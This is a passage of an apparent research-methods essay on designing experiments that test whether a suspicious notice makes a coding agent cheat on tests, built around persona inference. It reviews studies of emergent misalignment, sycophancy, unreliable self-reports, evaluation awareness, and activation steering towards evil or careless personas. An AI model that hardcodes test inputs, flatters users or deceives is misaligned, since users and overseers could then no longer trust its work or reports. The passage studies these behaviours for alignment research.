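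A single misalignment score hides such differences, so an experimenter who reports only an average could easily mistake one character for another. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight models on 13 datasets and measured eight behaviours, including deception, flattery and discrimination. They scored each change on a scale where 0 is no change and 1 is the worst possible. Many pairs of trained models scored identically on the eight questions that most studies use, but 68% of those pairs differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour.

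Some misaligned models don't behave as a single character would. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, trained Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of harmful data and asked each version whether it more closely resembled a description of an aligned AI or a misaligned one. The versions trained on risky financial, medical or sports advice chose the misaligned AI at least 96% of the time. The versions trained on insecure code, security advice or legal advice always chose the aligned AI, although they had also become harmful. The legal version answered 92% of the test questions harmfully at least once in ten attempts.

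*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers another possibility, that harmful training damages the model's ability to keep characters apart. It suggests training a model on harmful data while preserving how it answers questionnaires under various assigned personas. If the Assistant still became harmful, this would show that its character can shift without such damage.

How far a behaviour spreads is partly predictable. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models on unsafe or flattering answers in one field and tested them in others. The more often a model showed the behaviour in the training field, the more often it showed it elsewhere, and the relationship was similar across models:

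Φ⁻¹(rate in another field) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(rate in the training field)

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, which makes the relationship roughly linear, with intercept α and slope β. A line fitted to the other models predicted a new model's rates well for flattery (median R² of 0.94, where 1 is perfect) but less well for unsafe answers (0.67).

The coding experiment could use increasingly strong notices to check whether the other traits change steadily as cheating rises. But Mukherjee and colleagues studied how one behaviour spreads to new subjects, which is probably easier to predict than how it affects different traits.

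### When the evidence is in the prompt

Examples in a prompt can have a similar effect without any training. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, put eight pieces of reckless advice about finance or extreme sports into the prompt of Gemini 3.1 Pro, then asked it questions, mostly on other topics. Gemini gave misaligned answers less than 1% of the time when the advice appeared as excerpts from documents, and about 30 percentage points more often when the same advice appeared as a series of answered prompts for the model to continue.

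This looks like persona inference, because only the first format presents the advice as the Assistant's own, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary instruction following could explain their results. When they put the reckless advice into real earlier turns of the conversation, Gemini gave misaligned answers less than 5% of the time. The rate rose by about 45 percentage points only when the user also told Gemini to keep following the same pattern, and it rose by about as much when the advice had come from a software tool. A tool's output reveals little about the Assistant's character, so Gemini may simply have been following the instruction.

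GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed no difference between examples and documents, so the effect isn't universal. Unlike these examples, a suspicious notice gives the agent no behaviour to copy, so if it changes many traits, copying can't be the reason.

One disadvantage of using a prompt instead of training is that the prompt stays in view during every test. The agent might reread its report more carefully because somebody doubts it, which would hide any carelessness that came from inferring a corner-cutting character. The prompt's wording may also influence answers directly. When Wu, Li and colleagues put a persona description in the prompt instead of training the belief, the belief's specific effect on questionnaire answers almost disappeared once they controlled for similarity of wording, whereas the effect of training remained. Even so, prompts produced the expected behaviour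 in 14 of 16 combinations of model and task, so they can influence what a model does as well as which phrases it prefers.

Prompts and training can also produce different profiles for the same trait. Hunter and colleagues found a correlation of 0.58 between the side effects of a system prompt and those of fine-tuning. For a prompt with eight examples, the correlation with fine-tuning was 0.67 in a base model but only 0.16 in the chat model made from it. If each method simply selected the same character, the profiles should be more alike. Hunter and colleagues conclude that the persona selection model is on the right track but leaves a lot unexplained. The best comparison for a suspicious notice is therefore another prompt, such as a biography, rather than a model trained to be bad.

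Some complications apply only to training. Fine-tuning moved Qwen3.5-9B back towards its base model whichever trait Hunter and colleagues were targeting, and even data meant to teach no particular trait shifted its behaviour. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) links the spread of a behaviour to how the persona in the training context relates to the default one, a question that inoculation prompting also raises. A notice doesn't change the model's weights, so it can't cause lasting damage.

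Some cases fall in between, because training gives the prompt its effect. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* reports personality tests of a model that had learned an invented word. With the word in the system prompt, the model's scores for narcissism, psychopathy and manipulativeness rose almost to the maximum, conscientiousness and agreeableness fell, and openness hardly changed. A change of character should produce this kind of mixed pattern, but the test recorded multiple-choice answers rather than behaviour.

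### Asking the model what it is like

Asking the agent whether it is careful, honest or inclined to flatter people would be much less work. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested how far such answers can be trusted. They measured 12 models on nine sets of tasks, covering behaviours such as flattery, lying under pressure and exploiting flaws in a test. Each model then predicted how often it would show the behaviour in different situations. For example, it predicted how often it would abandon a correct answer in each of many academic subjects when a user objected.

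| What the model predicted | Average correlation with its actual behaviour |
|---|---|
| Its own behaviour, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Its own behaviour, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The behaviour of capable AI agents in general, after seeing the same questions | 0.28 |

The 0.04 means that a model's description of itself was almost useless. Seeing the questions helped, but asking a model about AI agents in general worked at least as well as asking it about itself. The average of what other models predicted about themselves did better, at 0.35. The predictions apparently captured something about how AI assistants behave, but little about what set each model apart. For harmful behaviours, models' estimates from a description were 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Frontier models' self-reports were not detectably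 more accurate.

The coding experiment needs a slightly different check, of whether the agent describes itself differently depending on which notice it read. The result is also hard to interpret, because an agent that has just read "We doubt you will do this work honestly" may repeat the accusation without having taken on the character, and an agent that cuts corners might well claim to be careful. The versions of Qwen that called themselves aligned while giving harmful answers show that a model's description of itself can be very different from its behaviour.

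If the experimenter does use self-reports, they should also ask the same question about AI agents in general with each notice. If the suspicious notice lowers both ratings equally, it has probably made the model more cynical about AI rather than about the Assistant. A larger drop in the self-rating would be mildly interesting, but it can't replace measurements of behaviour.

### Ruling out weaker refusals and poorer work

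A broad change in behaviour can have causes other than a new character. The notice might make the model less inclined to refuse requests, or distract it and make all its work worse, and either could change many rows of a profile at once. Findings on emergent misalignment give some support to this objection. Vetter and colleagues found that harmful training suppressed features related to refusal. Domingues and colleagues found that the model that became most misaligned, Ministral 3 14B, also lost 6.7 points on tests of ability.

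Neither explanation accounts for all the evidence, though. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues repeated their experiment on a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests, and bad advice made it broadly misaligned too. In the other study, Gemma 3 4B lost almost as much ability as Ministral but became much less misaligned.

The coding experiment should record refusals separately from other answers. Refusing to help build a weapon is good behaviour, but refusing to summarise a report doesn't show whether the agent would reread the report. Domingues and colleagues count refusals as good behaviour for requests such as those about weapons and exclude them from measures such as flattery. They also exclude incoherent answers, which is sensible, but if one notice produces many more of these than another, the remaining answers may no longer be comparable. The experimenter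 should therefore report how many were excluded.

The profile should include several tests of ability, including some that require the agent to follow instructions at length. When a behaviour depends on knowledge, the experimenter can limit the comparison to questions that the agent answers correctly under both notices. Wu, Li and colleagues did this for "I don't know" answers. On questions that both versions answered correctly without that option, the version trained to believe it was incapable was still 2.7 to 5.6 times as likely as the other to choose "I don't know" when it was offered.

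Matched harmless text is another useful control. When Liu and colleagues told Gemini to continue a pattern of safe advice of the same length, it gave no misaligned answers, so neither the instruction nor the extra text was enough to make its answers worse. The neutral notice is the equivalent control in the coding experiment.

The profile can also include a task that a corner-cutter should do better than a careful engineer, such as finding the quickest way to finish a tedious form. An agent whose work was getting worse overall should become slower at this. If the agent instead finds the shortcut sooner, rereads its reports less often and does arithmetic as well as before, a change of character is much more likely than a general decline.

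## Comparing base models with chat models

If a suspicious notice changes many of an agent's habits, the model may have learned from ordinary text how distrusted people behave, or post-training may have taught it to react to accusations. A base model can help separate these possibilities because it can portray many characters but has had no post-training. If the notice has the same effect on a base model as on the chat model made from it, pre-training was probably enough to produce the effect.

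Base models need a different kind of prompt from chat models, so a careless comparison mixes the effect of the prompt with the effect of the model.

### Writing the scenario as a transcript

Base models don't reliably follow system prompts, and a small one can't work through a long coding task. The experimenter can instead write the task as an unfinished log. The log labels its speakers "Operator" and "Assistant", includes the notice, the task and two failed repairs, and stops where the Assistant must decide on its next change.

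The experimenter then measures the probability of two fixed continuations. One is code that recognises the test inputs, and the other is a further attempt at the repair. They should be equally long, because longer text is usually less probable, and the experiment needs several such pairs. The outcome is the log odds of the shortcut, and the framing effect D is the difference between the two notices:

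L(x) = log p(shortcut | x) − log p(repair | x)

D = L(suspicious notice) − L(neutral notice)

With natural logarithms, a D of 0.7 means that the suspicious notice doubles the odds of the shortcut.

Pronouns can also distort the comparison because, as Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, post-training establishes the convention that "you" means the model. A third-person notice avoids this problem: "The operator doubts that the Assistant will do this work honestly." Similarly, in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) replaced a system prompt telling the model to be evil with a description of a man called Alex who meant to cause harm, then asked what Alex would do with a neighbour's lost wallet.

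The chat model should get exactly the same log. The test also needs arms that use the chat model's template, the fixed markers that separate the turns of a conversation. The framing effects in this table are hypothetical.

| Model | Format | Notice | Framing effect (log odds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Transcript | Third person | 0.2 |
| Chat | Transcript | Third person | 0.3 |
| Chat | Chat template | Third person | 0.7 |
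| Chat | Chat template | Addressed to "you" | 0.9 |

With the format and wording fixed, the effect rises only from 0.2 to 0.3 after post-training. An experimenter who ran only the conditions in the top and bottom rows would conclude that post-training had made the effect more than four times as large. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) treats a comparison as clean only when both models receive the same plain prompt.

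Earlier work that Laubrock reviews suggests that much of what chat training adds is concentrated at the chat template's markers. Without them, a chat model may partly go back to predicting a document, and the Assistant persona may be only partly present. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) used identical prompts for base and chat models, then retested 21 chat models in their own formats in case the shared prompt had put them at a disadvantage. The notice experiment should also report results with and without the chat template. If the effect appears only with the template, it may depend on the Assistant persona, or it may be a reaction the model learned in that format.

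### Putting both models on the same scale

Percentages can hide an effect in a model that almost always, or almost never, takes the shortcut. In the running example, the suspicious notice multiplied the odds of cheating by about 1.4, which raised the rate from 12.5% to 16.8%. The same change in the odds would raise a rate of 97% only to 97.9%, though both changes are 0.35 in log odds.

This saturation is common. Laubrock asked six base models and their chat versions whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. In 23 of 36 conditions, the model gave the same answer for more than 95% of the texts, although its log odds varied from text to text. Some base models' answers also depended mostly on the order of the options. The base version of OLMo 2 7B labelled 89% of short chat messages as AI-written with one order and none with the other, so experimenters should test both orders and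 average the results.

A base model may also fail to attempt the task. Laubrock excluded a condition from the statistical comparisons if the model gave the two permitted answers a combined probability below 30%. That check works for one-word answers, but for lines of code the experimenter can read a sample of free continuations to see whether the model attempts to repair the function.

Worked examples help a base model follow the format, but they can also change the character it infers. An example of the Assistant working honestly is evidence that the Assistant is honest, and probably stronger evidence than the notice. The examples should therefore show a neutral task, such as choosing a file name.

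Log odds can also mislead, because post-training can make all of a model's log odds more extreme. Laubrock told the models that either 20% or 80% of the texts were AI-written. An ideal observer who believed this would shift its log odds by ln 16, or 2.77, between the two prompts. The base models shifted by 0.18 to 1.40, and five of the six chat models by 3.67 to 10.93. But the chat models' log odds also varied much more between texts of the same kind. Relative to that variation, the shift was 0.9 to 3.3 standard deviations in the base models and 2.0 to 5.3 in the chat models, a much smaller difference.

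If a notice has three times the effect in the chat model, the chat model might therefore just react more strongly to everything. The note about a faulty Test 7, used earlier to check whether a model can discount evidence, is a useful comparison. If post-training triples the effect of that note too, it hasn't made the model especially sensitive to suspicion.

### Four possible results

| Result | What it counts against | What remains |
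|---|---|---|
| Effect in both models | A reaction learned only in post-training | Persona inference, facts, familiar stories, emotion, surface wording and perhaps an implied request |
| Effect only in the chat model | Simple effects of wording or familiar stories | A trained reaction, an implied request, or inference about a persona that post-training created |
| Effect only in the base model | A trained reaction as the cause | Inference about the document, or a persona effect that post-training has hidden or suppressed |
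| Opposite effects | Any single route that works the same way in both models | Several routes at once, or one that post-training has reversed |

An effect in both models doesn't prove that the base model inferred anything about the Assistant. A base model predicts a document, and the notice is also evidence about that document's genre and author. Logs in which an operator openly doubts an AI may be more common in thrillers and papers on AI misconduct than in company records, and the AIs in those thrillers and papers often cheat. The calculation is the same as for personas, but with genres instead of characters.

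An experimenter can separate these two explanations by putting two agents in the log, giving them equally hard tasks and addressing the notice to only one. Cheating should rise mainly for that agent if the base model has inferred something about that agent, but for both if it has inferred that the text is a thriller. The experimenter should swap the agents' names and order between runs.

A recent base model may also imitate reactions that developers trained into earlier assistants, because web text collected since the release of ChatGPT includes many chatbot transcripts. Replacing the Assistant with a human contractor is a partial check, since a reaction copied from chatbots should then weaken. If the training data is public, the experimenter can also search it for distrustful notices. Laubrock searched all 939,344 conversations in OLMo 2's fine-tuning data for tasks like those in the study.

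Even a base model might represent whether a prompt is a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple classifier could separate test prompts from ordinary ones using the activations of OLMo 3's base model. However, the test prompts came from benchmarks and the ordinary ones from real conversations, so the classifier may have relied on differences in subject matter.

If the effect appears only in the chat model, persona inference could still explain it. Post-training may have created the persona whose honesty the notice calls into question. For the base model, the next speaker in the log could be almost anyone, and the likely characters may not differ much in how they handle a failing test.

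Pre-training may still have played a part when an effect is missing in the base model. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) studied the origins of human-like biases in OLMo 7B and T5 11B. On one measure of whether beliefs distort logical judgement, both base models scored near zero on a scale from −1 to 1. After fine-tuning, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 0.50.

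To test whether fine-tuning data explained the differences between OLMo and T5, the researchers swapped the models' datasets and trained each combination with three random seeds. Across 32 biases, models that shared pre-training resembled each other more than models that shared fine-tuning data. OLMo and T5 also differ in size and architecture, but versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, which are more alike, gave a similar result. Pre-training can apparently leave a tendency that becomes visible only after further training.

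An effect that appears only in the base model is also compatible with persona inference. Suppose the base model gives the corner-cutter a probability of 30%. A notice with a likelihood ratio of three then raises cheating from 25.0% to 38.1%. If post-training has cut that probability to 0.1%, the same notice raises cheating by only 0.1 points, even though the chat model applies the same likelihood ratio. Adding a poor work record would raise the chat model's probability for the corner-cutter, and the notice's effect should then return. If post-training has instead taught the model to ignore such notices, adding the record should barely change the notice's effect.

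Opposite effects in a base model and its chat version are the hardest to explain with a single mechanism. After an accusation, a base model might continue the story of a mistrusted machine that misbehaves, while the chat model might have learned to be careful. Training can reverse a response. In Laubrock's experiment, Gemma 3 4B's base version tended to rate AI-written newspaper text as more AI-like than human text, and its chat version did the reverse with the same plain prompt. When this happens, each model needs separate tests, because an explanation that holds for one may not hold for the other.

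### Agreement with a stated opinion

Sycophantic agreement is the tendency to abandon a correct answer because the user states a wrong one. Chen and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B to find out where this tendency comes from. Their main experiments used multiple-choice science questions that the chat model reliably answered correctly. On 32.8% of these questions, adding a sentence such as "I believe the answer is (B)" could make the chat model switch to a wrong answer.

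The researchers looked for the cause in the model's attention heads, which move information from one part of the text to another. They copied each head's output from a run without the opinion into a run with it, and measured how far this restored the original answer, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). Some heads in earlier layers carried the user's opinion, while some in later layers retrieved whichever answer the model then gave.

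The base model's prompt was plain text, with the user's opinion replaced by the bare statement "The answer is (B)." The chat model was then retested with the same wording inside its chat template.

| Heads | Shared among each model's ten strongest | Correlation between the models | Average effect in the base model | Average effect in the chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early heads, which carry the opinion | 7 | 0.68 | 0.051 | 0.116 |
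| Late heads, which retrieve the answer | 9 | 0.96 | About 0.12 | About 0.12 |

Post-training seems to have amplified a mechanism the base model already had. The doubling in the top row probably overstates the change, because the average covers the heads that were strongest in the chat model, and some of those will have ranked highly partly by chance. Across all the early heads, regressing chat effects on base effects gave a slope of 1.33.

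The matched arm also has a confound, because only the chat model had its template. The late heads were almost identical in the two models, so the template can't have amplified every head, but it may have strengthened the early ones. Running the chat model on plain text would show whether it did.

The base model could copy the stated answer without inferring a character. "The answer is (B)" isn't attributed to any particular user, and documents that state an answer often repeat it, so copying it is good prediction. Post-training may have turned this copying into deference.

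A suspicious notice also differs from a stated answer, and is probably more like the question "Are you sure?", because neither names an answer. When the user asked only that question, the chat model relied on mostly different early heads than it did for stated answers, with four of the top ten in common. Chen and colleagues compared the base and chat models only on stated answers, so we don't yet know whether a response to mere doubt predates post-training.

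### How training changes the effect of a persona

*How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied 57 attributes of assigned characters in seven pairs of base and post-trained models. Both models in a pair received the same plain-text prompts. Each prompt gave one fact about a person, such as "You accept moderate risk", then described a situation and asked for a choice between A and B. The persona effect was the change in the log odds of A when that fact changed.

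Persona effects after training averaged 0.76 to 4.96 times their original size, depending on the pair of models, and generally kept their direction. Multiplying all of a base model's effects by a single number accounted for 62% to 79% of the squared size of the trained model's effects on new questions. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a smaller result in the same direction in *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks*. They isolated parts of Llama 2 13B that favoured wealth-seeking answers, and these parts scored 0.5 to 5 percentage points higher in the instruction-tuned version than in the base model.

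In OLMo 3, early post-training amplified persona effects in 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and task, but the effects of gender shrank in all three tasks. Despite this variation, giving every combination its own multiplier reduced the typical prediction error for OLMo 3 by only about 4%.

These results suggest that what a base model has learned about how characters differ largely survives post-training, as the persona selection model would predict. But the prompts stated the attribute outright, so Zhou and colleagues measured how training changes p(y | c), the behaviour of a known character. The effect of a suspicious notice also depends on p(c | x), the character that the model infers from a hint, and training could change that differently. Their method also multiplies the base model's effects, so it can't represent an effect that post-training creates and the base model lacks.

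The study gives three practical warnings for a notice experiment:

- **Another company's base model is a poor substitute.** After rescaling, one trained model's persona effects typically accounted for only 47% of another's, well below what the model's own base version could predict. This is a serious limitation for anyone studying a closed model whose base version isn't public.
- **Each notice needs many wordings here too.** In all six pairs tested, multipliers learned with one set of wordings predicted less well after rewording than multipliers learned afresh.
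- **Long prompts can bury an effect.** Inside a full personal profile, persona effects in base models shrank to between 2% and 10% of their size in a short prompt. A single notice in a long log may be just as hard to detect, and rounding errors in the model's calculations may matter.

### Testing every checkpoint

Comparing only the first and last models can't show when during training an effect appeared. Some developers publish checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. The OLMo checkpoints include copies saved after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate sample conversations, and after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains it to prefer the better of two responses. A final stage uses reinforcement learning.

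Zhou and colleagues found that SFT rearranged persona effects, while DPO mostly scaled them up or down together. They tried to predict the effects after each step by multiplying all the earlier effects by a single number. For SFT, this left 63% to 97% of the error they would have got by predicting no change, compared with only 22% to 31% for DPO. The two steps changed OLMo 3's persona effects by similar amounts, so the difference isn't just due to DPO doing less. Laubrock also found that most changes in the authorship judgements came with SFT.

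Other behaviours change later in training. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that OLMo 3 became harder to push towards evil or sycophantic behaviour only at the DPO stage. Yet *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) found that, in the same family of models, DPO raised the rate of harmful responses to a set of harmful role-play prompts from 39.3% to 70.0%. An experimenter who does not test the model after every stage could easily attribute a change to the wrong kind of training.

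Checkpoint names can also mislead. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), SFT for OLMo 3's Instruct model starts from a model already given SFT for reasoning. The step from base to Instruct-SFT, which Zhou and colleagues treat as one stage, therefore covers two rounds of training. OLMo 3 also has "RL-Zero" versions, which are trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. If the notice affected one of these, imitation of the SFT conversations couldn't be the reason. Even the word "base" needs checking, since Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use it in *More Than Just Style* for chat models they have not modified.

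Checkpoints from pre-training can show when a model first represents the relevant characters. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found directions for several traits within the first 0.22% of OLMo 3's pre-training, and these directions could still influence the finished chat model, but humour had barely emerged by the end of pre-training. If a notice has no effect at an early checkpoint, the model may not yet be able to portray a character who cuts corners.

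If the effect first appears after SFT, it could be a trained reaction or an inference about a new persona, because SFT also teaches the model to portray the Assistant consistently. Timing alone can't distinguish the two. The sample conversations used in SFT are the obvious place to look for a trained reaction.

Changing the training data would be a stronger test. Laubrock fine-tuned OLMo 2's base model several times on the same 20,000 conversations, sometimes adding about 2,000 examples. When the added examples were correct judgements about who had written news articles, the model improved on newspaper and textbook passages but got the authorship of chat messages backwards. A small amount of training data can evidently set the direction of a model's response, even to texts unlike those in the examples.

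The same design would work for the suspicious notice. One version of the model would train on ordinary conversations plus 2,000 in which an assistant becomes more cautious after an accusation. A second would get the same accusations with no change in the assistant's caution, and a third would get unrelated examples. If only the first version became more cautious after a suspicious notice, the best explanation would be that training taught it that reaction. If all three became more cautious by the same amount, learning to be an assistant would be enough to produce the effect. The experimenter could then use uninformative notices and trait profiles to test whether the effect depends on the Assistant's inferred character.

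## Comparing a prompt with activation steering

A biography of someone who cuts corners is a useful comparison for a suspicious notice, but because it is text, the model may find facts in it, take it as a request or react to its vocabulary. Activation steering avoids these problems by changing the model's internal activations without adding text. If steering an agent towards a careless character changes the same habits as the notice, and by similar amounts, the notice may well work through the character too. The test needs access to the activations, which for most researchers means using an open-weight model.

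### Making a steering vector

As a model reads, each of its layers represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers, called an activation. To make a steering vector, the experimenter runs the model on two contrasting sets of texts and records the activations at one layer, often at the last token of each text. The vector is the mean for one set minus the mean for the other:

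d = mean activation on corner-cutting texts − mean activation on careful texts

Anything the two sets have in common roughly cancels out, and anything that differs between them stays in d. To steer the model, the experimenter adds a multiple of d at the same layer while the model runs:

h′ = h + m d

Here h is the original activation, h′ is the steered one and m is the steering strength. A positive m pushes the model towards the corner-cutter and a negative m towards the careful worker.

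Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes an automated way to find a steering vector for any trait from its name and description. The system writes prompts that elicit the trait and prompts that elicit its opposite, then subtracts the activations for the second set of responses from those for the first. In Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, adding the "evil" vector made the models talk about unethical acts, and adding the sycophancy vector made them flatter the user.

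Prompts also changed how active the vectors were. Anthropic wrote system prompts that ranged from discouraging a trait to encouraging it. The activity of the trait's vector before the response began predicted which persona the model would adopt.

This suggests an easy first measurement for the coding agent. The experimenter puts each notice in the prompt in turn and measures how far the activations extend along d before the agent writes anything. If the framing works through persona inference, the reading should be higher for the suspicious notice. But Anthropic's prompts openly encouraged the traits, so a notice that only hints at one may have a much smaller effect.

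### Running the comparison

The texts used to make the vector d should have nothing to do with suspicion, trust or coding tests. For example, one pair might contrast a baker who weighs the flour with one who guesses the amount. If the careless characters also had distrustful managers, d would partly represent distrust, and that alone could make steering reproduce the notice's effect.

Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*, wrote 500 pairs of opposing reactions for each of five personality traits, with both reactions in a pair responding to the same situation. They then looked for features of the model's activations that responded to only one kind of reaction. Their conscientiousness feature was active in 347 of the 500 conscientious reactions and 31 of the opposite ones. After they rewrote the texts with different words and sentence structures, the counts were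 349 and 20, so the feature probably depended on more than vocabulary.

The experimenter next calibrates the vector on one behaviour by giving the agent the neutral notice, steering it at several strengths and measuring how often it cheats. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) uses a measure called steerability, the slope of a straight line relating steering strength to the model's average preference for the target answer. If the slope is near zero, the vector doesn't work on this task, so there is no steering effect to compare with the prompt's.

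In the running example, suppose that each unit of steering strength adds 1 to the log odds of the corner-cutter. The cheating rate is 12.5% without steering, 14.0% at a strength of 0.5, 16.3% at 1 and 24.0% at 2. Steering matches the suspicious notice's rate of 16.8% at a strength of about 1.1, because the notice's likelihood ratio is 3 and the natural logarithm of 3 is about 1.1.

The experimenter then fixes that strength and measures the other behaviours in the trait profile. This table shows a hypothetical result that would favour persona inference. All changes are in percentage points, relative to the neutral notice without steering.

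| Behaviour | Suspicious notice | Persona vector | "Desperate" vector | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheats on the coding tests | +4.3 | +4.3 | +4.3 | +0.3 |
| Rereads a report before sending it | −5.2 | −4.9 | −1.1 | −0.4 |
| Praises a user's weak essay | +2.6 | +2.8 | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| Gets an arithmetic question right | 0.0 | −0.2 | −0.3 | −0.2 |

The persona and "desperate" vectors are calibrated to match the notice's effect in the first row, so only the other rows are evidence. In those rows, the notice's effects are much closer to the persona vector's than to the "desperate" vector's. If the model were reacting only narrowly to the notice, those rows would be mostly unchanged.

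The experiment needs several random vectors of the same length as the persona vector, to test whether any disturbance of that size would make the agent careless. This control may be too easy to pass, though. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, found that Llama responded selectively to the vector for the task being tested, but Qwen also responded to several other structured vectors of the same size. Vectors for irrelevant traits, such as humour, are therefore a useful addition.

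The emotion control matters because steering towards "desperate" made Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheat more. The experimenter should calibrate each emotion vector to produce the same cheating rate as the notice, then compare the other behaviours. The experimenter should test more than one emotion because emotion vectors can overlap. In *Stories in Space* (2026), for example, steering for sadness also affected a model's belief in anger.

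Even a close match shows only that the notice and steering resemble each other. To test whether the notice's effect depends on the persona representation, the experimenter must remove that representation while the notice is in the prompt.

### One formula for prompts and steering

Bigelow and colleagues offer a reason to expect prompts and steering to be comparable. On their account, both change how strongly the model believes that a concept, such as a persona, applies. Their equation for the log odds of a persona has a term for each:

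log odds = a m + b + γ N^(1−α)

Here the log odds compare the persona with its absence. The other symbols are:

- **m** is the strength of steering, and **a** is how much one unit of strength adds to the log odds.
- **b** is the log odds with no steering and no examples. It is negative for a persona the model rarely adopts.
- **N** is the number of examples in the prompt, each showing the model answering as the persona would.
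- **γ** (gamma) is the overall strength of the evidence from the examples.
- **α** (alpha) controls how quickly further examples lose value. At 0, every example counts equally.

The steering term assumes that the model represents the persona as a direction d, and that the persona's log odds depend linearly on how far an activation extends along it. Adding m·d to the activation then changes the log odds by an amount proportional to m, whatever the prompt. Bigelow and colleagues therefore describe steering as changing the model's prior belief, and examples as adding evidence. The last term assumes that later examples add less evidence, with the nth adding an amount proportional to n^(−α). The total from N examples is then roughly proportional to N^(1−α).

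The main tests used 1,000 questions for each of five personas: psychopathic, Machiavellian, narcissistic, morally nihilistic, and convinced that life has no meaning. Each question asked whether a statement was something the model would say. The persona's answer was "yes" to half the questions and "no" to the rest, so a model couldn't match the persona by always agreeing. For each persona, the researchers combined 29 steering strengths with 25 prompt lengths, from no examples to 128, and fitted the four constants to the 725 average results.

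The correlation of 0.98 mentioned earlier, for Llama 3.1 8B, is an average across the five personas for strengths that the researchers had left out of the fit. It is somewhat flattering, because with many examples the model nearly always matched the persona, and those cases are easy to predict. The crossover, the number of examples at which the persona becomes more likely than not, is a stricter test. Setting the log odds to zero gives:

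N* = [−(a m + b) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

Predicted and observed crossovers had a correlation of 0.97 in Llama, 0.91 in Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.97 in Gemma 2 9B. The equation also worked for the much larger Llama 3.1 70B, which adopted the personas after far fewer examples.

For example, if a = 1, b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the log odds are m − 4 + √N. Without steering (m = 0), they reach zero when √N = 4, which takes 16 examples. Steering with m = 1 reduces this to 9.

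| Examples in the prompt | Probability of the persona, no steering | Probability of the persona, m = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% | 4.7% |
| 4 | 11.9% | 26.9% |
| 9 | 26.9% | 50.0% |
| 16 | 50.0% | 73.1% |
| 25 | 73.1% | 88.1% |

The same steering always adds 1 to the log odds, but this adds about 3 percentage points with no examples and 23 with nine, so percentages are again a misleading scale.

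### Why adding up is not enough

The fit is good evidence that examples and steering combine in a simple way. It is much weaker evidence that either works by changing an inferred character, because any two influences on a yes-or-no outcome can add up in log odds. For example, a prompt might add 1.1 to the log odds of a "yes" by implying a request, and a vector might add 1 by making the word "yes" more likely. Together they could add 2.1 without involving a character.

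Bigelow and colleagues also assume that the probability of a persona's answer equals the probability of the persona. They never measure the persona separately, so the equation would fit just as well if the examples changed only the answers. The equation also fits tasks without a persona; the correlation was 0.96 when the researchers taught a model to swap the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative" in a sentiment test. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) uses a curve of the same form, including the N^(1−α) term, for models learning the structure of a graph from examples.

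The prompts also contained repeated demonstrations, which a model could simply imitate, and the equation has no term for tone.

The terrible work record described earlier allows a sharper test. It makes the corner-cutter almost certain, and the corner-cutter cheats only 60% of the time. If the persona vector works by making the corner-cutter more probable, it should add almost nothing to the cheating rate, just as persona inference predicts for the notice. If the vector pushes the agent directly towards the shortcut, it could still add several percentage points. Bigelow and colleagues could not use this test, because in their equation the probability of the persona's answer can approach 100%.

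Two interventions can also lead a model to the same answer now but make it respond differently to what comes next. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed this with coin tosses in *Same Answer, Different Future*. They made a vector from records of tosses with 75% heads and records with 25% heads, and added it briefly at the end of a record. At first, the steered models predicted the next toss as if they had seen a different record.

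After sixteen further tosses, Llama 3.1 8B retained at most 12% of the steered difference and Qwen3 8B at most 24%. They retained more of the differences between real records, 42% and 43% respectively. A neutral passage of the same length did not remove the steered difference, so the new evidence must have done so. Qwen3.8 27B, however, retained 40% of the steered difference with steering at sixteen positions and 29% of the difference between real records.

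Later evidence doesn't remove steering that continues throughout, as it does in Bigelow and colleagues' experiments. A coding agent sees a lot of new evidence during a task, including its own failed repairs. The experimenter should therefore compare the effects of the notice and the vector before and after the agent reads the same further text, such as a good work record.

### How closely steering imitates a prompt

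Ordinary activation steering does not closely reproduce what a prompt does inside a model. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) ran models on the same response with and without a prompt that elicited a trait, then subtracted the activations to measure the prompt's effect. The prompt had a strong effect at some tokens and almost none at others, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector at every token.

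In Llama 3.2 3B, steering a single layer for sycophancy moved that layer's activations further from those the prompt produced. The match improved in later layers, which suggests that the model partly corrected the disturbance.

Heyman and Vandeputte then trained vectors to imitate prompts, with a steering strength that varied from token to token. They tested the vectors on three traits: evil, sycophancy and making things up. The table shows how strongly responses displayed each trait, from 0 to 100, when steered responses were as coherent as prompted ones.

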